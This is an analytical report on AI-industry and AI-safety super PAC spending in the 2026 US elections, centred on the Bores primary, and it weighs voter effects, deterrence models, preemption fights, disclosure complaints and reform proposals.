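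The required share rises if some of those voters chose someone other than Lasher, as they easily could with six other candidates on the ballot. If only half of them chose Lasher, each lost supporter would change the gap by 1.5 votes on average, and the ads would have needed to sway about 2.7 percent of voters. If none of them chose Lasher, the figure would be 4 percent.

| Share of lost Bores voters who chose Lasher | Change in the gap | Share of all voters the ads had to move |
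|---|---|---|
| All | 2*p* | More than 2% |
| Half | 1.5*p* | More than 2.7% |
| None | *p* | More than 4% |

Two percent is large compared with the average effect of zero in general elections, but it is possible in a primary. The ads about Bores's work at Palantir also partly fit Kalla and Broockman's first exception, because they accused him of something that Democratic voters strongly disliked. The effect of the attacks from December and January had probably faded by June, but Leading the Future spent most of its money in the last eleven weeks.

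Bores's supporters also ran ads. If those ads moved a share *q* of voters from Lasher to him, the two campaigns together changed the gap by 2(*p* − *q*). Safety-aligned groups spent about $19 million for Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. If each dollar moved as many voters on either side, *q* would be more than twice *p*, and Lasher would have won by more if neither side had spent anything. The last million dollars of ads usually moves fewer voters than the first, so the difference between *p* and *q* was probably smaller. Attack ads may also have been more or less effective than ads praising a candidate.

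Leading the Future's ads could still have been decisive in the sense that Bores might have won if his allies had spent $19 million and his opponents nothing. But his allies were unlikely to spend that much if his opponents spent nothing, since Larsen, at least, said he was spending because of Leading the Future's threats.

### What voters think about AI

A CNN poll in September found that more than 75 percent of respondents had fears and concerns about AI's growth, according to Rouhandeh, and Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers in their area. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported.

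Unease about AI does not make it a priority when people choose a candidate. In a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. A ballot measure on a data center covers a single issue, but a voter who worries about AI may still choose a senator based on prices, health care or dislike of the other party. Axios found in July that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

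Data centers may be an exception, because they are local and people connect them with their electricity bills. Andrews campaigned on them along with the cost of living, the war and health care. State AI laws and safety reports have much less to do with most people's daily lives, which helps explain why super PACs that exist to fight over those laws so often ran ads about other issues.

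## The arguments for and against, and the effect on lawmakers

### How a threat can work without spending

Even ads that move few voters can affect policy if lawmakers change their bills to avoid being targeted. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, modeled this deterrence mathematically. In their model, an interest group makes each candidate an offer that depends on what both candidates do. A candidate who supports the group's policy may get money, but if she refuses, her opponent gets it.

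Suppose a state legislator writes an AI bill requiring companies to report serious accidents. A super PAC warns her that it will spend $500,000 supporting her opponent unless she drops that rule. She expects to lose three points in the next election if the ads run, but only one point, from voters who want the rule, if she gives in, so she drops it. The super PAC still has its $500,000 and can use it to threaten the next legislator. If she expected to lose four points by dropping the rule, she would keep it, and the super PAC would have to spend the money or show that it was bluffing.

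More generally, let *T* be the sum the group threatens to spend and *g* any gift it makes to the favorite. Let *c* be the cost of the advertising a candidate would need to win back the votes lost by giving in. The favorite gives in if *c* is no more than *T* + *g*. The underdog gives in if *c* is no more than *T* − *g*, because the favorite gets *g* even when the underdog cooperates. In Chamon and Kaplan's example, a $2,000 gift and a $10,000 threat win as much support from the favorite as a $12,000 gift would, and as much from the underdog as an $8,000 gift would. With a $500,000 threat and no gift, a group could win concessions worth up to $500,000 from each candidate without spending anything.

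Low spending therefore proves neither low nor high influence, because a group can spend little whether or not anyone fears it.

The model could explain why industries give so little compared with what they gain. American sugar producers gained about $1 billion from federal subsidies and trade barriers in 1998, but gave only $2.8 million in that two-year election cycle. Their PACs also held $800,000 in reserve, which they could have threatened to use in any of 435 House races.

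Chamon and Kaplan checked their predictions against House elections from 1984 to 1990. Groups that gave to both parties almost never funded both candidates in the same race, and they gave more to safe winners than to candidates in close races. Both patterns fit the model, but a group that only wanted good relations with the next officeholder would also give to safe winners, and the evidence of actual threats is anecdotal.

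The model also leaves out primaries and rival interest groups, both of which mattered in the Bores race. In the model, a group never has to carry out its threat, because the candidates already know what it will do. Leading the Future's $8 million attack on Bores makes more sense as an attempt to convince other lawmakers that its threats were real.

### Donors and access

There is better evidence that money gets donors access to lawmakers. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports a randomized experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked 191 congressional offices, all of one party, to meet some of its members. The members who wanted to attend were all campaign donors. Emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices called them donors, and the other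 emails called them constituents.

A member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to meet the donors in eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5 percent), compared with three of the 127 others (2.4 percent). With so few meetings, the size of the effect is uncertain, although a gap this large would rarely arise by chance. The main difference was in whom the donors met, because offices that knew about the donations were only slightly more likely to grant a meeting of any kind (48 percent, compared with 43 percent).

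The emails did not mention any donations to the member in question, and a super PAC that has spent $500,000 on a member's race would presumably get at least as much attention. But the experiment provides little evidence about votes. Only nine members signed on to the bill during the study, the same share of each group of offices.

### What lawmakers did

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, is the main precedent. Sledge describes Fairshake's method as building a huge fund, punishing opponents of the industry and rewarding friends in both parties. In 2024, it spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and Brown lost. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act with votes from both parties. The act set federal rules for stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency usually tied to the dollar.

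The law passed after the spending, but also after the election of a Republican Senate and a president who favored crypto. The House had also passed a broader crypto bill in May 2024, with 71 Democratic votes, months before Brown lost. Fairshake was already spending by then, so some of those Democrats may have voted out of fear, but nobody can say how many. Brown's return to the Senate in 2026, despite $64 million of crypto money on the other side, probably makes lawmakers less afraid of the next threat.

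In Utah, the pressure came from the White House. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, wrote a bill requiring the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety and child-protection plans. A House committee passed it unanimously. Axios reported that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died, and a local child-safety advocate blamed the letter, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). In Florida, the House speaker refused to bring up an AI bill that the Senate had passed and Governor Ron DeSantis supported. The speaker said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

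Fiefia then ran for the state Senate, attacking AI super PAC money, and beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the June primary. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) presents this as successful defiance. But McCay blamed his loss on gas prices, food prices and housing costs, and dozens of incumbents in Republican states had lost primaries in the preceding weeks, according to Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah voters have felt ignored for years* (2026). Fiefia's win shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, but not that defiance won him votes. His AI bill still failed, and not all the opposition to it came from fear. In Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI*, McCay said he was skeptical of people who try to "scare society into regulations".

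Leading the Future's threats seem to have lost force after the Bores race. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* quoted a person familiar with the network's strategy who thought it was unlikely to attack another candidate the same way. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI said that politicians no longer seemed "particularly afraid" of the network. Brad Carson of Public First called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress thought Carson was spinning. Calvin and Carson want lawmakers to believe that the threat is gone, but the anonymous source's account of the network's plans supports their view, and the network did not run another attack on that scale.

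### Where preemption stands

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed the preemption law that Leading the Future wants. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

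Pressure from Washington may still have changed state policy. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over the original law. Events in Colorado, Utah and Florida suggest that states yielded more clearly to the federal government than to any super PAC.

In Congress, the leading proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The RAISE Act's main duties fall in those areas. But in November, Trahan published an outline that would let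 states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one.

That outline is closer to Public First's position than to Leading the Future's, but Public First's spending is not the most likely reason. Democrats will control both chambers in January, and they did not need AI money to win them. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but sees a chance for a federal standard.

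### The case for the spending

Independent political spending is speech that the First Amendment protects. Lawmakers who write rules for an industry should expect its investors to argue back, including during elections, and voters can ignore the ads. If the ads persuade almost no one, as much of the research suggests, they seem unlikely to buy an election.

But a right to spend does not make the spending good for the public. The threat of spending can change what lawmakers do without persuading any voters. The Brennan Center, which supports campaign finance reform, points out that the Supreme Court also voted 8–1 for disclosure in *Citizens United*, because voters need to know who is speaking in order to judge what they hear.

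Leading the Future's case is mainly about policy. Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI, keep workers from sharing in its benefits and "erect a patchwork of regulation", according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*. Developers offer the same model nationwide, so if states set conflicting rules, a company has to build different versions or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Following the strictest rule lets one state's legislature make policy for the other 49. Small companies have the most trouble paying lawyers to track the rules.

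This is a good argument for a national law but a weaker one for attacking Bores, whose law spares small companies and was partly matched to California's. States can reduce conflicts by copying each other's laws. Congress could also end the conflicts by adopting strong rules, so the cost of conflicting laws does not determine how strict the national standard should be.

The network also said at its launch that it would oppose candidates whose policies "enable China to gain global AI superiority". If the first country to build much more capable AI gains a lasting military or economic advantage, even a short delay could have serious consequences. But the length of the delay depends on the law. Requiring a large company to publish a safety plan and report incidents should slow it much less than banning new data centers. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI,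 suggested after the primary that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher wants a moratorium on data centers and Bores does not. By then, OpenAI supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models.

Defenders can also argue that the industry was responding to an existing campaign. In 2024, a year before Leading the Future existed, Encode co-sponsored a California AI safety bill, and the bill's author accepted several changes that Anthropic had asked for. In Utah, Encode paid for a poll and then for mass texts urging people to press their representatives to support Fiefia's bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*. Safety advocates were clearly organized and had money. But AI companies were also lobbying on state bills, and pressing lawmakers to pass a bill is different from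 spending millions to end its author's career.

### The case against it

In its September study, Campaign Legal Center argues that a tiny group with a direct financial interest in AI rules is drowning out the rest of the public. Other industries are also spending heavily. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* found that crypto, AI, large technology and online betting companies had supplied $294 million, or 57 percent, of corporate spending on the midterms by that point.

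A defender could reply that AI money was only about 2 percent of outside spending on congressional races and that many of the candidates it supported lost. But one group can matter much more in a single primary than it does nationally. Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the advertising for Chris Gober in his Texas primary, according to the Texas Tribune.

Critics also object to punishing a lawmaker for one bill. Unions, gun-rights groups and environmental groups do the same, and voters may choose a candidate on a single issue. The attack on Bores is harder to defend because he had compromised. Leading the Future accepted the amended RAISE Act but then spent most of its $8 million against him. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, a threat works only if giving in removes it. A lawmaker who watched this race could reasonably conclude that compromise offers no protection.

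Both networks' television and digital ads also "largely avoided" AI, the issue behind the spending, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Campaigns generally talk about whatever wins votes, and no law requires a super PAC to explain its motives. But lawmakers know why the money is coming even when voters do not, so an ad about immigration can deter a legislator from pursuing AI bills without giving voters a chance to say what they think of those bills. Guardrails Alliance, a group that favors regulation, was more open and attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI.

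### Payments to two Delaware companies

On May 5, 2026, Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint asking the FEC to investigate Leading the Future's two main affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, as it announced in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026). Think Big had paid Lantern Production Consultants LLC over $6.4 million, 96.8 percent of its spending. American Mission had paid Summit Ridge Media Group LLC over $4.1 million, 94.4 percent of its spending. The two companies had registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centers as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

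The two super PACs eventually spent a total of about $35 million, according to Citation Needed. If the companies kept receiving the same shares, about $33 million passed through them.

The complaint is about who received the money, since the super PACs' donors are mostly public. Campaign Legal Center argues that the companies are shells and that federal law requires the super PACs to name the businesses that did the work. If the companies are genuine contractors, the case is much weaker. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, the Center suggests the real vendors may have wanted to avoid criticism for opposing AI regulation or working for both parties. That motive would be embarrassing rather than corrupt, but hiding the vendors could still break the reporting rules. The Center's announcement lists no FEC ruling, so these remain allegations.

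### The same tests for Public First

Public First discloses less than Leading the Future's super PACs because so much of its money passes through a nonprofit, and its ads were no more open about AI than theirs.

Public First's best-known donor, Anthropic, also has a commercial interest. Anthropic is worth close to $1 trillion and is preparing to go public, according to Campaign Legal Center. It could benefit from rules that cost its competitors more, and the chip export controls that Public First wants would hold back Chinese rivals. But Anthropic would also have to follow the safety rules. Large companies often favor regulation because it keeps out small competitors, though a law like the RAISE Act does little of that because it exempts small developers. A company can profit from a good rule, just as Andreessen Horowitz could profit from blocking a bad one, so a donor's motive justifies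 checking its arguments but not rejecting them.

It is less clear whether Public First's spending corrects an imbalance or adds to one. Chamon and Kaplan's model has only one interest group, but a second is easy to add. If a rival promises to spend *R* defending a lawmaker, a threat to spend *T* against that lawmaker shrinks to *T* − *R*. Leading the Future spent less than half as much as Bores's allies did, so the next lawmaker who writes a safety bill has less reason to fear it. Calvin told Politico that the allies' money undermined the plan to intimidate lawmakers.

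However, a lawmaker who needs that protection now depends on the donors who provide it. Public First can also threaten lawmakers. Its network spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans in Colorado, and Carson said he "would welcome another fight like Bores". The counter-spending makes the contest between the two AI camps more equal, but it leaves people without millions to spend even further behind.

### The donors' second thoughts

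Some of the people closest to the funding came to doubt that the spending was worthwhile. Leading the Future had said that Greg and Anna Brockman would give $50 million in total, but the second half, due in early 2026, never came. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The missing gift may explain part of the gap between the total the network claimed and the total in its public filings.

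Employees had criticized the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance. Both Guardrails Alliance and Carson have claimed some credit for the change in OpenAI's attitude. Brockman's message shows that the spending caused problems inside the company, but it doesn't show that the spending failed to influence lawmakers.

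Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in October and said the industry's political spending was not working (Charles, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*). Altman had a motive to say so, since OpenAI had spent months distancing itself from Leading the Future, but the results up to then supported him. The network had not won a preemption law, and the seat it fought hardest over was about to go to another supporter of the RAISE Act.

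The donors may have gotten more from the less visible part of the program. Leading the Future spent much of its money supporting likely winners in safe seats, as Chamon and Kaplan expect of an industry group that wants influence over policy and does not care who wins. Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests that such a group can expect better access to lawmakers. Any benefits would show up in meetings and in the wording of bills, and it is too early to judge them because the new members do not take office until January.

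### Proposed reforms

The DISCLOSE Act and the Honest Ads Act would require all groups that spend on federal campaigns to name their major donors, and would extend campaign finance rules to online ads. The House has passed these measures several times, according to the Brennan Center. They would affect Public First Action more than Leading the Future's super PACs, which already name their donors. Opponents of disclosure can cite *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (2013), a survey experiment suggesting that publicity discourages small donations. That finding supports a high reporting threshold, but not anonymity for someone who gives $10 million.

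Move to Amend's *The New Political Kingmakers* argues that disclosure is not enough, because knowing who paid for an ad does not help the people who could not be heard over it. Campaign Legal Center's long-term goal is to end unlimited spending, which would require a new Supreme Court ruling or a constitutional amendment.

Chamon and Kaplan's model supports limits for a different reason. A cap on spending also caps what a group can threaten to spend, which weakens its influence. But with weaker threats, the group may have to make more actual contributions to get what it wants, so reported spending could rise even if the reform worked.
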